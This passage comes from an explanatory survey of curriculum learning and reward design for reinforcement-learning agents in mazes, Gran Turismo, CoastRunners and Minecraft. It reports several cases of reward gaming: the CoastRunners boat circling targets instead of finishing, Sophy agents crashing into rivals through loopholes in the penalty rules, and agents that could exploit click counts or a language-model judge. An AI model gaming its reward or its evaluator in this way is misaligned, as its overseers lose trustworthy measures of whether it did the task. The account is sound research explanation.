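| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| At random | 69% | 0.01 |
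| By learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The older methods kept training agents mostly on maps they had mastered. Judged by learnability, their selections were hardly better than random maps.

Rutherford and colleagues' own method is Sampling for Learnability. With the default settings, the teacher draws 5,000 random levels every 50 training rounds and lets the current agent play them without learning from them. The teacher then calculates p(1 − p) for each level and keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. The agent trains half on these and half on new random levels. In JaxNav, the teacher kept only 100 maps, and the agent trained on nothing else.

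Rutherford and colleagues ran experiments in four domains: JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four robots, ordinary grid mazes, and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with three million combinations of rules and goals. They ran each method ten times on single-robot JaxNav and the grid mazes, and five times on the other two. To measure how agents performed on their hardest levels, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels and let each agent try every level ten times. They then retested each agent on the levels where it had done worst, so that bad luck in the first test would not affect the result.

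Sampling for Learnability did better than the older methods in all four domains, mainly on difficult levels. With one robot, all the methods had similar success rates averaged over all 10,000 maps, and most did about equally well on the hand-designed grid mazes. With four robots, the older methods did no better than random maps. Every method in the four-robot comparison had the same number of training updates, but a run took about 25 hours with Sampling for Learnability and 18 with ACCEL. For single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, the researchers reduced the number of updates to keep computing time comparable.

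Regret itself was probably not the problem. When Rutherford and colleagues used true regret, 1 − p, and only solvable maps, it worked about as well as learnability in single-robot JaxNav. When they also allowed unsolvable maps, it did badly because the teacher selected them. Monette and colleagues later used true regret with their own method in grid mazes, and their agents did better on the hardest levels than agents trained using learnability.

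Leaving out levels that the agent always fails or always solves may matter more than the exact formula. Choosing uniformly at random from the remaining levels also beat the older methods, though by less than p(1 − p) did. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since used learnability to select levels that a language model writes.

### When useful mazes are rare

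Sampling for Learnability and Prioritized Level Replay can only select from the levels a random generator produces. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods in mazes with a key and a locked door. In many random layouts, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. The agent can learn to fetch the key from only a few layouts, and those become harder to find as mazes get larger.

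In their method, DEGen, the teacher builds the maze while the agent explores it, deciding what new squares contain as they come into view. The teacher can therefore earn reward throughout the attempt, which makes it easier to train than one that has to finish the maze first. They also proposed a new estimate of regret, which is roughly the highest return the agent predicted during an attempt minus the return it then got. A maze that the agent has never solved scores 0, to keep the teacher from selecting impossible ones.

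All the test mazes required the key. The table shows how often agents solved them after training on mazes of different sizes, averaged over eight runs:

| Method | 13×13 | 17×17 | 21×21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEGen, new estimate | 93% | 78% | 80% |
| ACCEL, new estimate | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| Level Replay, new estimate | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 68% | – | – |
| Random mazes | 52% | – | – |
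| Level Replay, MaxMC | 29% | – | – |
| Level Replay, positive value loss | 3% | – | – |

In the small mazes, Level Replay with either of the older estimates did worse than random mazes. The new estimate closed most of that gap, and at 17×17 Level Replay was about as good as DEGen. DEGen had a large advantage only at 21×21. Every method got the same number of updates, but training with DEGen took about four times as long as with the replay methods, which is probably not worth it in small mazes.

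Random sampling failed more clearly in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, where most random layouts are impossible. Agents trained with Sampling for Learnability solved two of the 20 test puzzles some of the time and never solved the others. ACCEL with MaxMC did best. It could make a puzzle slightly harder by adding a single box, so it could progress gradually from easy puzzles to difficult ones.

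Liu and Chen (2026) made that kind of path explicit in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PATH, starts with an empty room and adds one to five blocks at a time, up to 60. It moves on to the next maze when the agent's average return passes a threshold. If that doesn't happen within a set number of tries, PATH abandons the sequence and starts another.

On ten difficult test mazes, PATH's agents solved 98% on average, compared with about 80% for ACCEL and Level Replay. On 1,000 random layouts, PATH's agents solved 99.4%, those from the other two methods about 98%, and agents trained on random mazes 95.0%. Liu and Chen ran each method five times but did not compare PATH with Sampling for Learnability or DEGen. Training in the mazes ended before PATH's second phase, which selects levels by positive value loss, so these results come only from adding blocks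 and checking that the agent had mastered each step.

PATH also worked for a simulated two-legged walker that collected reward as it moved over rough ground. Its agents solved 11% of random terrains, compared with 4% for ACCEL. A score threshold replaced the success state, but the trainer also had to know what makes a level harder. In a wilderness, for example, the trainer could add another wolf each time the agent survived 1,000 steps.

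### Mazes decided by chance

Suppose the only way to the exit is through a door that opens on half of all attempts, whatever the agent does. Once the agent knows the way, its success rate stays at 0.5. Learnability is then 0.25, the highest possible score, so the teacher will keep selecting this maze even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

The other rules differ in how they handle this maze, and in what they need from the task:

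| Rule | What the teacher needs | Result in the coin-flip maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse curriculum | A known exit and success rates | Keeps the starting points in use |
| True regret | The best possible return | 0 |
| PAIRED | A second agent's returns | About 0.44 with four attempts |
| Value loss | A reward and the agent's predictions | Never settles at 0 |
| Learning progress | Success rates over time | Close to 0 |
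| Learnability | The current success rate | 0.25 |
| PATH | An order of difficulty and a threshold | Gives up if the threshold is above 0.5 |

PAIRED goes wrong because it compares the second agent's best attempt with the first agent's average. The best of four attempts succeeds 94% of the time, so luck alone makes the second agent look more skilled.

Learning progress gives the right result for the maze, but it can't distinguish an agent that depends on luck from one that is stuck. An agent that solves half its attempts because it hasn't found a better route has the same flat learning curve as one that solves half by luck.

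Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with two outcomes. In a simulator, a trainer could make a random task deterministic by fixing the random events in each level. The door would then always open in one version of the maze and never in another, and both would have a learnability of 0.

Monette and colleagues address the other restriction. When there are only two outcomes, p(1 − p) is the variance of the agent's result, so they replace it with the standard deviation of the return on a level. They found that returns can also vary a lot on levels where the agent does very badly, so they multiply the standard deviation by a bell curve that gives less weight to levels whose average return is far from the overall average.

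This score needs no success state, but it relies on nothing in the level being random. In a wilderness, it could favour a world where a single wolf determines whether the agent survives for 100 steps or 1,000.

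## Racing: progress along the track as reward

A race has an obvious success state, the finish line, but a reward for crossing it comes too late to teach an agent much, so racing agents usually earn reward for the distance they cover along the track. The best-known example is Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI built to race against people in *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic PlayStation driving game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes how the team trained it to beat some of the world's best players.

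### Rewarding metres instead of lap time

Sophy chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake ten times a second. Its discount factor was 0.9896, so a reward about 6.6 seconds away counted for half its value. A lap of the Lago Maggiore circuit takes about 114 seconds, so at the start of the lap, a reward for completing it would count for about seven millionths of its full value.

Sophy's main reward was how many metres the car had advanced along the centre line of the track since the last decision. At 200 km/h that is about 5.6 metres, and a slightly faster car immediately earns slightly more. Driving backwards loses what driving forwards earned, so the car earns almost nothing by pacing back and forth, the habit that trapped the agent in the corridor. Wurman and colleagues took this measure from *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).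 After less than 73 hours of training, the agent in that paper beat the best known human lap times in all three settings tested.

Measuring progress along the centre line avoids the problem that straight-line distance caused in mazes with dead ends, because the centre line follows the road round every bend. This requires a map, but finding the route is easy on a racetrack, unlike in a maze. The agent still has to learn how to take each corner at the limit of the tyres' grip.

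Trainers can also check the reward against lap time, which they measure separately. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained agents for a small real car with a reward for progress, then judged them by lap time, adding five seconds for each crash.

A race can go on for any number of laps, so the trainer has to end each attempt at some point. In *Race to Recovery* (2026), an attempt ends when the car leaves the track, and the agent gets no further reward. An attempt also stops after 4,096 steps, but in that case the training algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards the agent would have earned by driving on, so the time limit doesn't distort what the agent learns.

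### What the other rewards corrected

Rewarding progress alone led to several kinds of bad driving, so Wurman and colleagues added seven more terms to the reward. They tuned the weights by hand for each track.

| Reward term | How it works | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Course progress | Pays for metres gained along the centre line | Lap time comes too late to guide learning |
| Off-course penalty | Grows with speed and time off the track | Cutting corners |
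| Wall penalty | Grows with speed and time against the wall | Hitting walls |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Applies when tyres slide sideways | Losing control of the car |
| Passing reward | Pays for metres gained on a nearby car and charges for metres lost | Following an opponent instead of overtaking |
| Any-collision penalty | Applies to every contact with another car | Loopholes in rules about fault |
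| Rear-end penalty | Grows with the difference in speed | Knocking cars off the road from behind |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Applies when the agent probably caused the contact (one track only) | Aggression that a larger general penalty would cure only by making the agent timid |

Rewarding progress alone can encourage corner cutting, because a car that drives across the inside of a bend advances quickly along the centre line. Sophy therefore earned no progress reward while off course and also received a penalty. Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes an agent trained without the penalty on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the game's version of the Le Mans course. It drove faster laps, but its shortcuts would have incurred 28 seconds of penalties under the game's rules.

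At Lago Maggiore, removing the penalty raised the agent's average lap time from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds and reduced the share of laps it completed within the track limits from 98% to 90%. The penalty seems to have helped the agent learn to drive fast on this track, as well as keep to the rules.

The agent had learned to follow the car in front if it was fast enough, because that earned plenty of progress without the risk of a crash. The passing reward corrected this. It applied to opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Before weighting, moving from 40 metres behind a car to 20 metres in front of it earned 60 points, and falling back lost the same 60. This cancellation, which also makes potential-based shaping safe, kept the agent from gaining points by overtaking the same car repeatedly.

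### Practising one stretch of track at a time

Because the software could place cars anywhere on the track, the agent could practise a single corner without driving the rest of the lap. In the general training scenarios, it started with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby and drove for 150 seconds. The positions, speeds and opponents varied at random.

Some important situations still came up too rarely. In a slingshot pass, for example, a driver follows another car closely on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. The chance to do this may come a few times in a race or not at all. If the opponent always drives on the right, the agent will learn to pass only on the left.

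Wurman and colleagues asked a retired competitive driver which situations mattered most on each track and built extra scenarios around those situations. At Sarthe, the agent practised starts with eight cars, slingshot passes, and the final chicane (a tight sequence of bends) in light traffic. Simple controllers kept some opponents on a chosen side of the road.

All the scenarios ran throughout training, in proportions the engineers had set by hand. Wurman and colleagues report that they needed no sequential curriculum, because the skills complemented one another and the agent had to combine them in a race. But random variation in the training data made the agent lose skills it had learned. The researchers therefore stored the experience from each kind of scenario separately and used a fixed share of each in every update.

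One part of the training did respond to the agent's performance. When the agent lost control of the car in a test, the software saved the state from shortly before the mistake and used it as a new starting point. Like a reverse curriculum, this requires resetting the world to a chosen state, but the starting points come from failures rather than from the goal.

Earlier, in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Song, Lin and colleagues had used a curriculum to train an agent to overtake. It learned faster and raced better than an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but they didn't compare it with one trained on a fixed mixture of useful situations like Sophy's. The two projects make a good case for choosing what the agent practises, but they don't show whether the order matters.

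### Racing against champions

Sophy learned to get round the track within a few hours and was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference dataset within a day or two. It then trained for at least another nine days to gain the last few tenths of a second. In July 2021, three top drivers tried to beat its lap times. Sophy won by 0.2 seconds at Lago Maggiore and by more than 1.5 seconds on the other two tracks.

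In the team event on 2 July, four copies of Sophy raced against four human champions on three tracks. Sophy led 40–38 after two races. The third race, at Sarthe, counted double, and the human team won 86–70 overall.

Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces much of the defeat to situations that were missing from training. Sophy drove too slowly when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead, because it had rarely practised with a car at that distance. One copy braked and let a human driver retake a position. It had hardly practised defending, because its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once passed. Another copy spun when it switched mid-corner from a policy for driving alone to one for traffic.

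The engineers added scenarios for the missing distances, trained against stronger opponents and combined the two policies in one larger network. They also wrote tests for the faults they had found. In the rematch on 21 October, Sophy won 104–52. The rewards had changed only slightly, so most of the improvement probably came from the larger network, the added scenarios and the stronger opponents.

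Sophy remained weak at strategy. It overtook at the first opportunity on a straight, even when that left its opponent enough room to pass it again. It also fought to overtake cars that would soon have to slow down for a penalty, instead of waiting. Heavy discounting may partly explain this, since a reward 30 seconds away counted for only about 4% of its full value.

### Etiquette without a formula

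Racing drivers may defend their position but may not push others off the road. Human judges, called stewards, review collisions and decide who deserves a penalty, often considering what happened to the cars afterwards. Sophy's software could detect contact between cars but couldn't determine who was to blame.

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes attempts to turn these judgements into a reward. The first version penalised every collision, and the agent became too cautious, braking near opponents and giving way to them. To show the effect clearly, the engineers trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone else to pass and then drove on alone.

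They then tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame, but had too few labelled collisions, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without a penalty. About a week before the July event, test drivers reported that the agents were crashing into opponents to clear the way and would be disqualified for it.

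The final reward combined a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for the most obvious offences. The small penalty closed the loopholes because every collision now reduced the reward, and the larger penalties could target bad driving without making the agent avoid all traffic. By then the agent also drove better around other cars, so it could race close to them with less risk of a collision.

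The same reward could produce different driving behavior depending on the opponents used in training. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became less competitive. The engineers therefore chose a mix of opponents by hand.

The engineers also relied on human judgement after training, when they chose among thousands of saved policies. They first discarded most of them using lap times and collision counts. The rest went through a series of tests for separate skills, which Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) calls an "N-athlon". A committee then studied the scores and videos. The best candidates raced against each other and finally against test drivers, whose impressions counted in the decision. The races against test drivers exposed faults that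 the earlier tests had missed, such as agents that moved aside when a human driver lunged at them from a safe distance, a move their computer opponents had never made.

The engineers never found a complete formula for good etiquette. A reward that produced some well-behaved policies was enough, because experts could recognise those policies in a short race. Even then, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact in the October race at Sarthe, compared with one penalty and two warnings for the human team. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) still describes sportsmanship as the project's hardest problem. By then Sophy was a permanent feature of *Gran Turismo 7* and could drive more than 500 cars.

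### The boat that never finished

Most people understand the aim of the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* as finishing quickly and ahead of the other players. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for advancing along it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent on this score, assuming it would reflect success in the race.

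The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it didn't finish the race. Its score was still on average 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

The game therefore had a success state, but the reward did not measure whether the agent reached it. The problem was not visible in the score either, because the agent scored higher than people. Counting finished races would have exposed it. Rewarding progress along the course would have given the agent almost nothing for circling.

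DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. This explanation assumes an underlying reward for finishing quickly, but OpenAI trained its agent on the game's score, so someone would first have had to add that reward.

### Rewards written by language models

Designing Sophy's reward took experts a great deal of trial and error. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested whether a language model could do the work from a one-line instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Their system works in rounds:

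1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives the instruction and a list of the data available from the game. It writes ten reward functions as code.
2. Software runs each function on random inputs and sends any that crash back to the model for repair.
3. A filter checks how well each reward agrees with earlier judgements about which of two agents drove better, and keeps the best five.
4. The system trains an agent with each remaining reward. GPT-4.1, a model that can also process images, compares every pair of agents using video and driving data, and the system ranks them.
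5. A person watches the winner and writes comments, which go into the next round's instructions.

After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent with the winning reward for five times as long. They tested it in four-lap races against 19 built-in opponents, starting from last place. To check etiquette, they measured how long each agent spent in contact with other cars and off the track. They set the limit for each measure at the highest value among five new Sophy agents they had trained. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

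They ran the full system ten times, along with two simpler versions:

| Version | Final agents within both limits | Better average place than Sophy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten candidates per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten candidates per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments made the largest difference to etiquette. Without them, the system could still find a reward that trained an agent to beat Sophy, but most of its agents spent too long in collisions or off the track. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now old models, and newer ones may need less help.

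Ma and colleagues also tested the checks. When choosing between agents, the model agreed with human experts 74% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (79%). Its agreement fell to 63% when it had only video, so it relied heavily on the driving data. The filter in step 3 probably helped little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than chance and each round added only ten.

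All 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues analysed rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the track, but only 15.5% included a bonus for crossing the finish line. A reward's similarity to Sophy's had almost no relation to how well the agent raced, so comparing a new reward with Sophy's would not have been a good way to judge it.

Progress is a useful check even when the reward measures something else. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), GPT-5.2 revised a reward for steering a simulated car on ordinary roads. The first revision improved some measures of steering, but the car made less progress overall, so the reward needed further changes.

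Ma and colleagues took their limits on collisions and time off the track from Sophy, which had a reward that experts had already refined. They had no such reference for two new behaviours, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. Each behaviour took only one run to produce. People judged the results, but Ma and colleagues could not say how close either agent came to the best possible driving.

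## Minecraft: finding a diamond and building a house

In the video game *Minecraft*, players break a landscape of one-metre blocks into materials and build with them. Researchers have trained agents there on tasks with and without a success state, so the two kinds can be compared in the same world. Software can check whether a player is holding a diamond, but researchers have had to ask people whether a player has built a good house in the style of the nearby village.

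### The steps to a diamond

Diamonds lie deep underground, and mining one takes an iron pickaxe. A player who starts with nothing has to:

1. Break a tree into logs, cut the logs into planks and turn some planks into sticks.
2. Build a crafting table and use it to make a wooden pickaxe.
3. Mine cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe, then make a stone pickaxe and a furnace.
4. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe and smelt it into ingots.
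5. Make an iron pickaxe, dig down and find a diamond.

Every step toward a diamond produces an item that the software can detect. The recipes are part of the game's rules, so a trainer knows the order of the steps in advance.

### A curriculum over 107 items

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, the OpenAI study that measured learning progress with two running averages, trained an agent to play "Simon Says". The software named one of 107 items, from dirt to diamond tools, and the agent received a reward of 1 if it obtained the item within five minutes. The researchers counted an item as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts.

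When the software requested items at random and rewarded the agent only for obtaining the requested item, the agent learned to obtain only 17 items, all available on the surface. Making its first stone pickaxe earned the agent nothing unless the software had just requested one. The researchers therefore added an exploration bonus for obtaining any of the 107 items, whatever the current task. The first copy of an item earned 0.5, the second 0.25 and so on, before weighting. A further copy counted only if the agent held more of that item than at any earlier point in the episode, so it couldn't earn the bonus by dropping an item and picking it up again.

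The bonus also rewarded the agent for spending its five minutes on easy items instead of the hard one it was asked to get. The next version gave the bonus only for items that the agent obtained in less than 10% of attempts. Finally, the researchers replaced the random choice of tasks with a curriculum based on learning progress.

| Choice of tasks | Exploration bonus | Items learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
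| Random | None | 17 |
| Random | All items | 43 |
| Random | Items not yet learned | About 70 |
| Learning progress, gains only | Items not yet learned | 79 |
| Learning progress, gains and losses | Items not yet learned | 82 |

The version that counted only gains was unstable. When the agent got better at collecting saplings, the teacher gave it more tasks on the surface, and it forgot how to mine. Recovery usually took 1,000 to 2,000 training updates. When the teacher also counted losses, it brought the agent back to mining before the agent had forgotten much.

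Most of the improvement came from the bonus. The researchers did not test the curriculum without the bonus, so the curriculum alone might have done much worse. Each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, so they show only one run for each version, though they found little variation between runs. Even the best agent learned only a few of the items that require diamonds.

*Minecraft* also has a natural equivalent of the maze whose door opens by chance. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If it starts in one 20% of the time, learnability stays at 0.16 even after the agent has mastered the task, while learning progress falls to zero.

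### Diamonds without a curriculum

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained an agent to find diamonds without a curriculum or recordings of human players. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, learns to predict how the game responds to actions and improves its policy on predicted sequences of play. The agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. Three other algorithms, including PPO, never found one.

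DreamerV3 earned a reward of 1 for each of the 12 items on the way to a diamond, including the diamond itself, but only once per episode. It also earned 0.01 for each heart of health it gained and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost. The item rewards were probably essential because the first ones came much sooner than the diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, and the agent chose 20 actions a second with a discount factor of 0.997. A reward one minute away therefore counted for less than 3% of its value, and one 20 minutes away for practically nothing.

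DreamerV3's success shows that an agent can reach a diamond without a teacher selecting its tasks. But people had written down the chain of prerequisites and attached a reward to each one.

Finding a diamond at least once in every training run is also much easier than finding one in every episode. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023), the preprint of the same work, reports that by the end of training the agent got a diamond in 0.4% of episodes. Its average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best of the other algorithms. The agent had simpler controls than a human player. It could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke faster than usual because an agent that picks actions partly at random would rarely hold a button down for hundreds of steps.

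Even the test for a diamond needed fixing. Hafner and colleagues built their environment on MineRL, a research version of Minecraft that ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. Sometimes the diamond fell to the ground, and the episode ended before the agent could pick it up and receive the reward. The researchers discovered this by having people play the game.

### Recent diamond hunters

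A successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds entirely from recordings of the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) calls it the first agent to do so. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it learned from 2,500 hours of human play, and its *Minecraft*-specific rewards came from data stored with the recordings. Automatically finding subgoals for long tasks remained future work.

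For agents that use language models, the hard part is now finding the diamond rather than working out the recipes. *EviCraft* (2026) gave several agents the equivalent of an hour of play. Those using smaller "Flash" models made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of attempts but reached a diamond in only 32% to 40%. When they could also use game data about things they couldn't see, they reached one in 76% to 94% of attempts. A stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a diamond in 72% of attempts without that data. Doubling the time limit raised one Flash model's rate only from 32% to 46%.

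Researchers still use items and milestones to define success. In *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a test of agents that learn from experience, one task is to collect a cactus within 500 steps and another is to collect an emerald within 2,200. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the route to a diamond into 10 milestones and adds 14 more for defeating the Ender Dragon, a much longer task.

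### Building for human judges

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set tasks in the same game but provided no reward function. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they chose tasks involving concepts that a program can't easily identify. There were four:

- find a cave, within three minutes
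- make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, within five minutes
- build a pen beside a village house and put at least two animals of the same kind in it, within five minutes
- build a house that suits the village, within twelve minutes

The agent was instructed to build the house in an appropriate location without harming the village, then turn around slowly to show its walls and roof. The organisers preferred a house that differed slightly from its neighbours to an exact copy. The agent also had to decide when to stop, because no software could end the attempt on success. In the waterfall task, the "picture" was whatever the agent saw when it ended the attempt.

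Entrants received recordings of people doing each task and could use any method. The organisers showed human judges two videos at a time and asked which agent had done the task better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 judges had to pass a test of basic *Minecraft* knowledge and explain every choice. After removing 417 poor answers, the organisers had 3,049 comparisons from 65 people.

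They included two human experts and an agent that acted at random. Zero is the average score on each task:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Organisers' imitation agent | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
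| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

Both experts beat every agent on every task.

### How the winners did it

GoUp's advantage came largely from human programming. The team trained image recognition models to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. For the house, it in effect wrote its own chain of steps, with fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors, and a program that selected the next sequence based on what was on the screen. UniTeam's agent searched the human recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the person had done next.

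The 2021 winner, KAIROS, also combined hand-written behaviour with learned parts. The team trained an image classifier on about 82,000 labelled pictures and a navigation policy on the human recordings. The runner-up that year relied on imitation alone. Hardly any team made progress on the house, and all the entries had similar scores.

The third-placed team in 2021, NotYourRL, tried to learn the missing reward by training a neural network to predict which of two video clips was better. The team had no time to collect human judgements, so it labelled the clips by rule. It ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random actions, and later clips above earlier ones. The network predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training with its reward didn't visibly improve the agent. The network may have learned to distinguish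 people from a clumsy agent without learning what makes a house good. The team submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

In 2022, KAIROS trained its agent on actual human preferences as well as recordings, but these better labels did not immediately solve the problem. The agent's average score was −0.36, about the same as the −0.32 of the organisers' imitation agent, though the approach won a research prize.

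### What a trainer loses without a success test

Someone training an agent to find a diamond can measure its success rate automatically after every change. Shah and colleagues report that BASALT entrants, who had no such measure, found it hard to judge whether a change had helped. The public leaderboard should have helped them judge, but it had too few human evaluations, and its ranking turned out to be completely different from the final one.

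A curriculum would need far more judgements than the competitions collected. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) puts the judges' work on the 3,049 comparisons at 273 hours, or about 5.4 minutes each. If a teacher needed 200 judgements to estimate an agent's performance on one task, collecting them would take about 18 hours. Repeating this for 107 tasks would take about 1,900 hours, and the estimates would be out of date as soon as the agent improved.

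TrueSkill scores are also relative. If every agent improves equally, the scores stay the same, so results from different years are hard to compare. *BEDD* addresses this by providing videos and judgements of 17 players, including the two experts. Researchers can measure progress by using these players as fixed opponents for new agents, but each measurement still needs human judges.

Some measurements take less effort, such as counting mouse clicks. People clicked the right mouse button about 180 times while building a house, mostly to place blocks, so an agent that never clicks it has probably built nothing. Milani and colleagues suggest monitoring such numbers during training but warn against using them as rewards, because agents can easily exploit them. For example, an agent rewarded for clicks could scatter blocks across the village without building a house.

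The house also has no fixed list of prerequisites. A builder needs walls and a roof, but can make them in many ways and orders. A trainer could reward an agent for each wall, as DreamerV3 was rewarded for each tool. But a finished wall may be in the wrong place or style, whereas an iron pickaxe works equally well whatever the agent did before making it.

### Is building simply harder to control?

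Agents may have done badly at building more because placing blocks with a mouse and keyboard is difficult than because the reward was missing. Some evidence supports this. The organisers' first imitation agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) attributes this to how rarely people in the recordings pour water compared with their other actions. In 2022, the ability to place blocks was one of the main differences between entries. DreamerV3's simplified controls avoided some of these difficulties.

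However, control can't explain everything. GoUp's agent made waterfalls about as reliably as people did, but the judges rated it much lower for its choice of location and the quality of its picture. In the cave task, where agents had nothing to build, they still did far worse than people. GoUp's agent searched in sensible places but often failed to find a cave. Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector was at fault, which would mean that a large part of the problem was recognising success.

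People also built the house faster, in about 6.5 minutes on average, which is a third of the time experienced players need to find a diamond.

VPT, an OpenAI model trained on videos of people playing, is a closer comparison. It uses ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and one version obtained diamonds in 20% of attempts after OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning for nine days on 720 graphics processors. The BASALT organisers gave entrants VPT models as a starting point, but their own agent, a VPT model further trained to imitate people building houses, scored well below the experts. The organisers retrained each finalist for at most four days on a single graphics processor. The diamond and house-building results may therefore differ because of the reward, the computing power or the task itself.

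In a fairer test, one group of agents would build a house from an exact plan, which software can check block by block, and another would build a house for human judges. Both groups would have the same controls and computing budget, so the first group's results would show how much of the difficulty comes from building alone.

### A language model as teacher and judge

A language model can now supply both the tasks and the scores. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team describe an agent that plays many different games using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The agent is based on Gemini, Google's language model, and can practise in a new game as follows:

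1. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably do from its current position.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100 using a rubric, which covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on its scored attempts.

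The first model can also use the agent's results to choose tasks that the agent needs to practise. This would work like a learning-progress curriculum, but without a fixed list of tasks.

The team collected human preferences between pairs of videos to check the scores, and adjusted the scoring instructions until Gemini's scores matched those preferences on a small set of attempts. They then tested the method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. They first used a fixed list of tasks, to separate the effect of practice from that of task choice. Scores rose with each round of training until they passed 50 across the whole list, and on some tasks they exceeded those of human players. But the same kind of judge had guided the training and produced these scores, so an agent that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored well.

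The team had stronger checks on what the agent could do before this extra practice. In *Minecraft*, which was also new to the agent, they used the game's internal data to check whether it had succeeded. SIMA 2 completed tasks from 26 of 50 types, compared with two for its predecessor. In several other games, five people rated each video of a task that software couldn't check. The team also tightened some automatic tests to make the agent less likely to pass by accident, for example by requiring a message to stay on the screen for several seconds.

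SIMA 2 also supports the view that control is a separate skill. Without training on game actions, Gemini Pro succeeded at only 7% of the automatically scored tasks in the training games, even after considerable work on its instructions.

The fixed tasks in ASKA included gathering berries and putting out a campfire, and a video usually shows whether the agent succeeded at these. For a house in the style of a village, researchers would have to check the model's judgements of style and location against people's. Even people often have no clear preference, and in 2022 BASALT's judges called 44% of the house comparisons a draw.

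## Crafter and Craftax: survival turned into a list of achievements

A survival game has no finished state, but its designer can list useful things a player might do and reward the agent for each one. Crafter, a small two-dimensional research game, does this with 22 achievements that software can detect. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, presented it as similar to *Minecraft* but faster and simpler.

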